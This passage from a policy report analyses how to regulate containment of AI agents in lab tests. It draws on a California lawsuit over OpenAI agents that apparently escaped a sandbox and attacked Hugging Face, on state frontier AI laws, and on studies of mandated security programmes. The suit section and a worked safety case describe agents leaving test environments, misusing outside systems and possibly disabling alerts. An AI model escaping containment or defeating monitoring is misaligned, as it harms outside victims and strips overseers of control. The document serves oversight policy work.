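In Shavell's companion model, using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation holds firms that liability would not deter to a minimum level of care, and liability gives other firms a reason to exceed it.

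### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

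California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and lists similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

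OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The case is at an early stage. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

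OpenAI's ability to pay is unlikely to be an issue. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total $3.5 million. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every user whom OpenAI misled. Penalties of $3.5 million would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size, so the pressure would have to come from the claim on profits and from court orders.

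Tracing the harm is a more serious problem. Bonta says OpenAI did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Most victims are less able than a technology company to recognise an AI agent's work. The state could not count on a report from the developer either, because California's frontier AI law did not require one for this attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

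According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents it knows about and answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even a state with subpoena powers has had trouble finding out which incidents it could sue over.

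The suit is also only a partial test of judging by results. Bonta's case is largely about OpenAI's conduct before the attack, so a judge may have to decide what adequate containment would have been. Bonta also wants the judge to order changes in how the company works. If those orders named specific controls, the court would be using liability to set a prescriptive rule for one company.

### The pipeline directives

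The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security in the United States, has moved away from a list of security controls. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in May 2021 disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast, the TSA issued two directives. The second, in July 2021, required operators to adopt "an array of specified mitigation measures", write a response plan and have an outside party review the design of their systems every year (DHS, *Ratification of Security Directives*, 2023).

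Pipeline operators objected that the TSA was imposing office computing practices on their industrial systems, according to Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators*. In The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines*, Ron Fabela of the security firm SynSaber complained of "kitchen sink requirements that just didn't apply to pipeline environments." In December 2021 the TSA revised its deadlines for installing software updates, and in July 2022 it replaced the directive with a version it called performance-based.

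The new version sets four outcomes. Operators must separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if an attacker compromises the office systems, control access to critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and prioritize updates by risk. TSA (2022) said that every company is different and that operators needed freedom to use new technology and adapt to changing conditions. Supporters of outcome-based rules for AI labs give the same reasons.

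The TSA's pipeline directive supports judging labs by results less than its "results based" label suggests. Three of the four outcomes it requires are controls described in general terms, and none is a measured rate of successful attacks. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) explains that each operator writes a plan for achieving the outcomes, and the TSA approves the plan and then inspects the operator against it. Coglianese and Lazer would call most of this management-based. When the TSA and DHS explained the change, they gave no figures on whether it made attacks rarer or less harmful.

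The TSA's pipeline case is better evidence about lists of required controls. The TSA wrote its list quickly after a crisis, had to amend it within five months and gave up most of it within a year. Pipelines are a much more settled technology than AI agents, so a hurried list for AI labs could fit even worse. The TSA could at least correct its mistakes quickly, because its emergency powers let it skip public consultation.

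### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. It required, for example, that outside walls keep out water that could damage the building and that the structural frame last at least 50 years, but it did not tell builders which materials to use. Builders took up new kinds of plaster-like cladding, often on houses with narrow eaves or none, and many framed the walls with untreated timber. Rain that got behind the cladding could not drain or dry out, and the frames rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes had failed or would fail, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

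In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed the failure on weak accountability. The code gave builders and designers a lot of freedom, but the regulatory system did too little to hold them accountable for the results. Local councils and private certifiers, who competed for the work, approved designs without good evidence that the walls would stay dry.

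The inspectors could not watch a wall for 50 years before approving it, so they had to judge predictions of how long it would last. Liability did not solve the problem either. By the time owners found the rot, many developers had wound up the companies that built the houses, and the councils paid much of the compensation. Both of Shavell's conditions for the failure of liability were met, because the harm took years to appear and the firms that caused it could no longer pay.

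Liability should work better for AI labs than it did for builders in two respects. A lab's intrusions happen within days, and a big developer will probably still exist when a victim sues. But an inspector approving an evaluation environment, much like the New Zealand certifiers, would rely on a short test to predict how the environment will hold up, in this case against models that do not yet exist. New Zealand kept its performance-based code after the crisis, but it also began licensing builders and brought back requirements for treated timber.

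## The case for requiring labs to write and defend their own plans

Officials have to predict how well an environment will work with future models, whether they write a list of controls or approve the environment after a test. A management-based rule gives that job to the lab, which must work out how its own tests could go wrong, publish a plan for preventing it, and answer for any failure by its staff to follow the plan.

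The case rests partly on the difficulty of measuring containment, since even tens of thousands of clean runs give only modest assurance. There is also no settled list of controls to require instead. Specialists agree on a few basics, such as short-lived credentials, but disagree on larger questions. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while some of the experts in CRN's article want the most dangerous tests cut off from every outside network. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, five of which concern staff readiness, evidence and reporting. The agencies expect that "new technical solutions will continue to reshape the details of implementation", which is a good reason to keep those details out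 of a statute for now.

A duty to plan also takes effect earlier than a penalty for intrusions. The threat of a penalty may prompt a lab to check whether its package mirror has an internet connection, but a planning rule can require the lab to check before the test and record what it found. A regulator can then penalise a lab for skipping the check even if no intrusion has occurred.

### What a safety case for one run would contain

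A safety case has to give reasons, whereas a plan can be little more than a list of promises. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough. The argument holds only for a particular setting, since a model that is safe in a sealed laboratory may be unsafe with an internet connection. The paper suggests that regulators might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new system, but a safety case for containment would have to come before the test.

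In this invented example, a lab wants to know whether an unreleased model, with its filters off, can take over a simulated company network of 40 machines in a run of up to 12 hours. The lab has to show that the run is very unlikely to affect any machine not on a written list. It could split that claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no reason to leave the simulated network | A human tester solved the task using only the machines and software provided | A set-up error makes the task impossible, and the agent looks elsewhere for help |
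| No route leads outside | A script could not reach the internet from any of the 40 machines or from the package server, and hired hackers failed for two weeks | The model finds a flaw that nobody knew about |
| The agent would find nothing useful for attacking outsiders | Staff created every credential for this run, and each one expires after an hour | An old token is still sitting in a copied disk image |
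| Operators would stop the run before it did harm | In a drill, a forbidden connection set off an alert in two minutes and staff cut off the machines five minutes later | The agent disables the alert, or does the harm within seven minutes |

A reviewer would probably start with the last column. The changes the AI Security Institute made after its own incident would support three of the four claims. Its redesign of the evaluations relates to the claim about the agent's reasons for leaving, its tighter controls on internet access to the claim about the routes out, and its real-time monitoring to the claim about the chance of stopping a run in time.

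The lab could also estimate the overall risk. Let *a* be the chance that the agent tries to leave, *b* the chance that an agent that tries finds a way out, and *c* the chance that operators fail to stop an agent that has got out before it does harm. The chance of harm in one run is then:

*a* × *b* × *c*

Chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 multiply to a risk of 1 in 50,000 per run. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful escape is about 18 per cent. But the lab may have measured *c* in a drill with a simple script, and an agent clever enough to find an unknown way out may also be clever enough to switch off the alarm. If such an agent can always do so, *c* rises to 1, the risk per run to 1 in 5,000, and the chance of harm over 10,000 runs to about 86 per cent. The lab would therefore need evidence that the monitoring still works when the barrier has failed.

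A lab can't judge whether a barrier will hold without knowing how good the model is at breaking barriers, which is what the test is meant to find out. The lab could deal with this by starting with easy tasks in its tightest environment and using the results to justify the next, looser one, or by assuming that each new model is much better than the last. Either approach would have forced AISI to reconsider open internet access sooner than it did.

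Labs could not write a separate case for each of thousands of runs. They would have to write one for each template and state which changes, such as a new model or tool, require a new case.

### Plans that the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws that require a looser kind of plan, which they call a frontier AI framework. The European Union has a code of practice with similar commitments.

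| Instrument | When the duty to have a plan starts | Does it reach testing before release? | Security duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, where internal use poses a catastrophic risk | Describe how the lab protects unreleased model weights |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | The same, but "in detail" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California |
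| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Yes, throughout the model's life | "Adequate" protection of models and infrastructure, matched to a stated goal |

Most large developers already had such plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten matters, and to comply with it. The law applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

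Two of the ten requirements bear directly on internal testing. The developer has to describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those catastrophic risks. The act doesn't define "internal use", but testing a model on the company's own machines seems to count.

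A risk counts as "catastrophic", however, only if it is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could decide that a hacking test puts a few companies' data at risk but does not risk harm on that scale, and leave the test out of its framework. A similar threshold applies to incident reports, which helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under the act. Most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

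The security item in SB 53 covers only the theft or alteration of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It does not address containment, which protects people from the model. A framework could cover all ten matters without mentioning egress controls, credential lifetimes or emergency shutdown.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same ten items, so most of these limits apply there too. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of the act was more specific and required a safety protocol that described cybersecurity measures and detailed testing procedures, but an amendment replaced the protocol with a framework modeled on California's. New York's framework must still describe the ten matters "in detail", and a new office in the Department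 of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can make rules to implement the act. The office might be able to decide how much detail is enough, but it is less clear that it could require particular controls, because the additional requirements the act mentions all concern reporting and publication.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's ten items and adds a yearly independent audit. The framework duty begins a year after the act takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

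All three laws apply to companies that train models. A testing company such as Irregular does not have to publish a framework if it has not trained a frontier model. The developer's plan would have to cover how the developer supervises the contractor, but none of the ten items directly addresses that.

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk. It treats evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. This standard is more demanding than a lab's own description of its approach, and it rises as practice improves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, but the act's duty to assess and reduce systemic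 risks is binding.

The code's security commitments are broader than those in the American laws. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they cover physical infrastructure and insider risks as well as models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate measures depend on a specified "Security Goal", so two signatories with different goals may need different controls. The stated purpose is still to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, so the duty, as in California, is mainly to guard the model.

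Signatories also assess whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and decide whether to continue developing it. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and the measures against them before they place the model on the market. By then the lab may have been running dangerous tests on the model for months. A regulator who wanted to examine a containment plan before those tests began would need it much earlier.

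### Britain's preference for best practice

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

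That position partly reflects the institute's legal status. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill for access. It could not impose requirements itself, and it may be reluctant to call for them. Its statement is therefore weak evidence that binding rules would be a mistake, but better evidence that the technical details are still unsettled, since the institute has spent three years testing these models.

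Members of Parliament want to go further. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release. The committee thinks Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted laws for known risks. It also wants independent verification of safety claims and a power to restrict or halt deployment, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

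### From principles to rules

The institute's approach resembles part of a 2024 proposal by Schuett and colleagues. They recommend that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as best practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. In the meantime, regulators and independent third parties would watch closely how each developer complied. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

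The proposal depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks change quickly, that many safety practices are new, that developers know the most about improving those practices, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach may be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

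The assumptions hold for some containment measures but not others. Nobody has much experience of stopping a highly capable agent from finding unknown flaws in a sandbox, so a detailed rule about sandbox design would be premature. But expiring credentials and shutdown drills are ordinary computer security, and they look like good candidates for the kind of requirement that Schuett and colleagues accept can be specific from the start. It is also unclear how well regulators can judge a lab's practices. AISI probably has more relevant expertise than any other British public body, yet it misjudged the risk of its own test.

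*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how to implement California's SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies the means to check it. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

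The usefulness of a law of this kind depends on the evidence it collects, and a reporting duty that misses the Hugging Face attack leaves out the sort of event legislators need to know about. Ziosi and colleagues consider the act a first step, and want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity for evaluation. The contributors have ties to those the act affects, as one of the writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

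### Weak plans, faithfully followed

A lab can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly, and the penalties may encourage this. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

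Suppose one lab's framework promises "appropriate isolation" and another's promises that no credential will last longer than an hour. At each lab, an engineer carelessly issues a credential that lasts a week. The second lab has violated its framework and may be fined, while the first can argue that it followed its own. The second lab's lawyers will probably recommend vaguer wording next year, which state law allows if the lab publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

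Publication can expose weak plans, because journalists, investors and rival labs can see which ones barely cover containment. But the state laws let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity. A detailed account of a lab's network barriers would help an attacker, so the lab would have a legitimate reason to redact many of the containment details that matter most here.

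A better answer is to give a qualified official the power to reject a poor plan. The TSA has that power over pipeline operators, and Schuett and colleagues want regulators to be able to correct inadequate practices. The state AI laws do not require anyone to approve a framework before the developer uses it. New York comes closest. Its attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework too vague to count as detailed might not comply.

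Legislators could also combine the duty to plan with a few fixed requirements. If every lab had to use expiring credentials and hold shutdown drills, no lab could gain by leaving them out of its plan, and the plan could address questions that have no standard answer. Thaw's study of a similar mixture in American data security laws offers some evidence on whether this works.

Following a weak plan does not always protect a lab in court. The RAISE Act leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on such general laws. A judge in such a case can consider whether the lab's precautions were adequate, whatever its framework promised.

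None of these replies settles how much risk is acceptable. Under the state laws, each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a lab can set a lax threshold, soundly argue that it meets that threshold, and still run tests that most people would consider reckless. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government must decide what risks society should accept. A law based on that principle would set the acceptable chance of an escape and leave each lab to argue that its environment stays below it. The government would not have to choose the controls, but it would need people who could judge the labs' arguments.

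## Whether mandated security programmes lowered breach rates

Since the early 2000s, American banks and hospitals have had to write and follow their own security plans, which is roughly the duty that state laws now place on AI labs. The most encouraging study is from New York, where financial firms reported about 27 fewer breaches in the year after a new regulation. Most of the other studies either found no effect or could not separate the effect of a rule from other differences between organisations.

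### What the rules require

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the privacy of American medical records. Its Security Rule, which took effect in 2003, requires hospitals and health insurers to protect patient data with technical, physical and administrative safeguards. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) points out that the rule names no technologies. Each organisation decides which measures are reasonable and appropriate.

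Financial firms have a similar duty under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the Safeguards Rule under that act. The rule also took effect in 2003, and the bank regulators issued comparable guidelines. A firm must put named employees in charge of a security programme, identify foreseeable risks, choose controls for them, supervise its contractors, and revise the programme after testing it. Thaw classes both the health and the financial rules as management-based.

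| Rule | Who it covers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals and health insurers | Management-based |
| HITECH Act (2009) | The same, and later their contractors | Adds breach reporting and higher penalties to HIPAA |
| Safeguards rules | Financial firms | Management-based |
| Massachusetts Data Security Law | Any organisation that holds residents' personal data | Management-based, with some named controls |
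| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Banks, insurers and other firms that the state licenses | Management-based, with some named controls |
| FTC cases over unfair or deceptive practices | One company at a time | Liability, usually ending in an order to run a management-based programme |
| State breach notification laws | Most organisations that hold personal data | Disclosure, though the safe harbour makes them work like prescriptive rules |
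| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Firms that handle card data | Prescriptive, under private contracts |

Only the payment card standard is mainly a checklist. A study finding no benefit from HIPAA would be a reason to doubt the value of telling hospitals to write plans, but little evidence about whether a law requiring expiring credentials or shutdown drills would work.

### New York's regulation and three interventions with no effect

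In the 2021 doctoral dissertation *What Work?*, Grindal tested four American interventions using breach reports that organisations were required by law to file. Grindal used segmented regression, which fits one trend line to the breaches before a rule and another to those after it, to check whether the trend dropped or changed slope when the rule took effect. The analysis allowed for rules that came into force in stages and for changes in what organisations had to report.

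The Massachusetts law, the HITECH Act and the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham had no detectable effect on breaches. Breaches fell by about 27 in the year after New York's regulation.

An FTC case might have benefits that this method would miss. Thaw interviewed heads of security at large organisations in 2008 and 2009. One, from an information technology company, described using the FTC's action against the retailer TJX as a guide to what not to do. Without it, the company might not have thought of some of its own checks. If other firms learn from a case in this way, the benefit spreads gradually across many industries and doesn't cause a sharp change in the trend on the day of the settlement.

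New York's Department of Financial Services phased in its cybersecurity regulation between 2017 and 2019. Each firm must assess its risks and base a written security programme on the results. It must appoint a chief information security officer, test its systems for weaknesses, train its staff, limit access to customer data, prepare for incidents and set security standards for its suppliers. The regulation also specifies a few controls, chiefly encryption of customer data and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for anyone reaching the internal network from outside, though the security officer can approve alternatives. Firms must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year.

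The same firms became subject to all these duties within about two years, so any one duty, or several together, could have caused the drop in breaches. To isolate the effect of encryption, for example, a researcher would need to compare them with similar firms that had every duty except encryption.

Massachusetts law also requires a written security programme and names controls, including firewalls, up-to-date software and encryption on laptops, yet Grindal found no effect there. Naming some controls is therefore probably not enough to explain New York's result. New York's regulation differs in that it covers only one industry, whose firms the same department already licensed and examined, and requires senior people to certify compliance. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain the gap, but the four cases vary in too many ways to tell which difference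 mattered.

The finding may also be partly due to chance. If four tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent. A reason to believe the finding is that reports fell even though New York's firms had to monitor their systems more closely, which should have revealed more breaches. Grindal does not think the effect would generalise to other settings.

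The same New York department will house the office that implements the RAISE Act, so AI labs will answer to a regulator that has supervised security programmes before.

### Financial firms compared with other listed companies

Dinerman (2024), in *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, used difference-in-differences to compare publicly traded financial companies with companies in other sectors from 2005 to 2020. The two groups showed statistically significant differences in both the likelihood and the severity of successful breaches, though these differences may be small. Dinerman takes this as support, "with some caveats", for regulation as a way to improve private firms' security, which implies that the financial companies did better.

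A bigger problem is that the data begin in 2005, after the bank regulators' guidelines took effect in 2001 and the Safeguards Rule in 2003. With no data from before the rules, the method cannot subtract any difference in breach rates that already existed between the two groups. Banks guarded money and records long before these rules, and they might have had fewer breaches than other companies even without them.

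Dinerman also expected regulation to suit the financial sector because of its culture and behaviour. Bank managers are used to examiners, written procedures and sign-offs, while AI labs have much less experience of all three. Even if a rule had a large effect on banks, a similar rule might therefore have a smaller effect on labs.

### Thaw's argument from a slower decline

Thaw's study is the most direct attempt to compare kinds of rule, and its results favour a mixture of them. He used a public database of breaches that volunteers compiled from news stories and official records. After removing foreign and unsuitable cases, he had 2,107 breaches from 2000 to 2010.

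He could not compare states, because breach notification laws apply based on where the people in the stolen records live, and the database did not include that. He grouped organisations by sector instead. Health and finance were already under management-based rules when the states passed their notification laws, while most other sectors had no security rules. From the middle of the decade, health and finance were therefore under both kinds of rule, while most other sectors were under only the notification laws.

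Few organisations reported breaches before the summer of 2004. Reports then rose until the summer of 2008, as more states passed laws and more firms learned of them, and fell until the end of 2010. Thaw fitted straight lines to the data from that last period.

| | Health and finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the data, 2000–2010 | 810 | 1,297 |
| Average fall from one month to the next | 0.15 | 0.59 |
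| p-value of the trend | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| Fitted breaches in October 2008 | 14 | 25 |
| Fitted breaches in December 2010 | 10 | 10 |

The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real trend. The fitted levels are calculated from Thaw's slopes and intercepts, with months counted from January 2000.

Breaches fell almost four times as fast in the previously unregulated sectors as in health and finance. Thaw concludes that the older rules had helped health and finance, although the figures could also suggest that the rules had held them back. He assumes that by the summer of 2008 every organisation knew it had to report breaches, so any later fall reflects better security. He also assumes that all organisations had similar resources and reasons to improve, and that nobody can prevent every breach. Under those assumptions, organisations with weak security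 improve quickly because they have further to go, while competent ones improve slowly. The slow decline in health and finance would then reflect earlier progress, and Thaw infers that the mixture of older rules and notification laws may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone.

The inference fails in a simple case. If HIPAA and the Safeguards rules had achieved nothing, hospitals and banks had also ignored the notification laws, and their breaches had continued at a constant rate, their slope would have been zero. By Thaw's reasoning, the mixture would then have been infinitely more effective. Competent organisations would show a slow decline, but so would organisations that never improved, or ones that improved while attackers turned to medical and financial records. Thaw accepts that he cannot measure how many attacks each sector faced.

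The figure of four is also uncertain. The slope for health and finance has a p-value of 0.12, above the conventional limit of 0.05, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a monthly fall of 0.34 to a monthly rise of 0.04. With a fall of 0.34, the other sectors would have improved 1.7 times as fast. With any rise, health and finance would have been getting worse, and the ratio would be meaningless. The difference between the two slopes is larger than chance would easily produce, so the trends probably did differ. Thaw attributes the weak significance to a few unusual months and mentions further tests with stronger results. He also found that moving the starting date changed the ratio, and argues that even a ratio of two would matter.

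Some of the contrast comes from measuring the decline in number of breaches rather than as a percentage. The other sectors began with nearly twice as many breaches a month, so the same percentage improvement would have given them a steeper line. Between October 2008 and December 2010, the fitted number fell by about 60 per cent in the other sectors and 28 per cent in health and finance, which reduces the ratio between the two declines to a little over two. Thaw also does not divide by the number of organisations in each group. Both groups had about ten reported breaches a month by the end of 2010, but if there were far fewer hospitals and banks than other organisations, the hospitals and banks had a higher breach rate.

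The later paper *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in breaches after states passed notification laws, which weakens the premise that these laws drove the improvement after 2008. The decline in Thaw's data could have had another cause, such as fewer news stories about breaches or less work by the volunteers.

Thaw also concludes that adding directive rules to a management-based regime works better than management-based rules alone. His evidence is that breaches in health and finance kept falling after the notification laws took effect. That trend has a p-value of 0.12, and there was no reliable reporting in the years when those sectors had only their own rules. Thaw's breach counts therefore add little to the case for combining fixed requirements with a duty to plan at AI labs, which still rests on reasoning about incentives.

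### Voluntary and required spending in hospitals

Every American hospital has to comply with HIPAA, so researchers cannot tell whether it works by comparing hospitals, but they can test whether security spending does more good when a hospital chooses it than when it is required.

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated controls that hospitals bought before they had suffered a breach from those they bought in response to one. According to Johnson's summary, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, the data cover 2,386 hospitals over five years. The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a hospital with no breach so far will have one.

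In the version of the model that measures security controls by their cost, each unit of early spending reduced the risk of a breach by 4 per cent. Spending after a breach had no detectable effect. Legal pressure, which varied among the hospitals even though HIPAA covered all of them, reduced the risk by about 79 per cent for a hospital with no spending. But where that pressure existed, each unit of early spending reduced the risk by only about 1 per cent.

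Kwon and Johnson take this to mean that voluntary investment does more good than compulsory investment. A hospital that buys a product to satisfy a law may install it less carefully than one that has thought about its own weaknesses. The figures would also make sense if the law had already made hospitals fix their most obvious weaknesses, because further spending would then have fewer breaches left to prevent. In that case, the law and the spending partly substitute for each other, and the law most helps the hospitals that would have done least without it.

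An earlier study by the same two researchers reached a similar conclusion. Kroll (2014), a security company whose surveys supplied the data, reports that the study found complying with rules such as HIPAA improved protection among the worst hospitals, while organisations that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their investments. Kroll has a commercial interest in hospitals wanting more than basic compliance.

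In both studies, good management could explain part of the result. A hospital with a capable security team is likely to buy controls early, keep its plan up to date and suffer fewer breaches, even if the timing of the purchases has no effect on breaches. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for self-selection, but such corrections depend on how well researchers can model the hospitals' choices.

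### Security for show

Angst and colleagues tried to explain why hospitals were spending more on security and still suffering more breaches. They suspected that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to satisfy regulators and the public, while others adopt it substantively and build it into daily work. If so, a mandate could get both groups to comply but improve security only in the second.

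Angst and colleagues used data on up to 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013. The data include 938 breaches and a count of the security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. Across all the hospitals, those with more technologies were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two classes by how their breach risk changed over time. In one class the risk climbed steeply, and by 2013 it was about 38 percentage points higher than in the other, where it had been roughly flat since 2006. Hospitals in the worse class tended to be older, smaller, run for profit or religious, and slower to take up new technology. Theories about how organisations respond to outside pressure associate most of these traits with symbolic adoption, so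 the researchers labelled the class symbolic. They had expected teaching hospitals to fall into this class too, but most were in the better one.

Nobody observed whether a hospital had adopted anything for show, so "symbolic" is an interpretation of the traits associated with the class that had the worse breach history. The model built the classes from breach histories, so their breach histories should differ. The worse class must also be small. Only about 2 per cent of the hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a group with a risk near 40 per cent could have contained at most roughly one hospital in 18.

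Taken at face value, the estimates associate one extra technology with about 72 per cent higher odds of a breach in 2013 among substantive adopters and 43 per cent higher odds among symbolic ones, so they do not show that technology prevented breaches in either group. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals with more technology have more data worth stealing, or attract hackers by advertising their defences. They also checked whether breaches had led to the purchases, but changing the order of the years made little difference. Better detection may also explain the association, since a hospital with intrusion detection will notice breaches that other hospitals miss.

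The number of breaches depends heavily on how a study counts those at hospital groups. When a parent company had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital it owned, reasoning that most groups share a patient index. They counted 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010. Kwon and Johnson had found 234 using the same sources.

Symbolic compliance is still a plausible danger of a rule that requires AI labs to write plans. An auditor could check for it much more directly than Angst and colleagues could, by picking a week of test runs and comparing what the engineers did with the lab's containment plan.

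### Extending the health rule to contractors

The state AI laws largely do not cover outside testing companies. Health regulators faced a similar gap, because hospitals pass patient records to contractors such as billing firms and cloud providers. In 2013 the federal Omnibus Rule made those contractors directly liable under HIPAA and required them to comply with its Security Rule by that September.

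Contractors came under the rule years after hospitals did, which allows a rough test of a management-based mandate. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) analysed 6,612 breaches, each affecting at least 500 people, that organisations reported to the federal government between October 2009 and December 2025.

| Period | Breaches involving a contractor | Share of all breaches | Per 100 breaches without a contractor |
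|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 201 | 22.1% | 28 |
| 2014–2019 | 449 | 20.9% | 26 |
| 2020–2025 | 1,300 | 36.6% | 58 |

Contractors' share barely changed after 2013, though it should have dropped if the rule had made them much safer. A change that small could easily be due to chance. Their share then rose sharply after 2019.

The Omnibus Rule may still have helped. Hospitals were moving records to outside companies throughout these years, so a steady share of breaches could mean that contractors were handling more data with fewer failures per record. Direct liability also gave contractors a stronger reason to report breaches. Ignatovski links the later rise to cloud computing, the pandemic and ransomware, and does not claim to measure the rule's effect.

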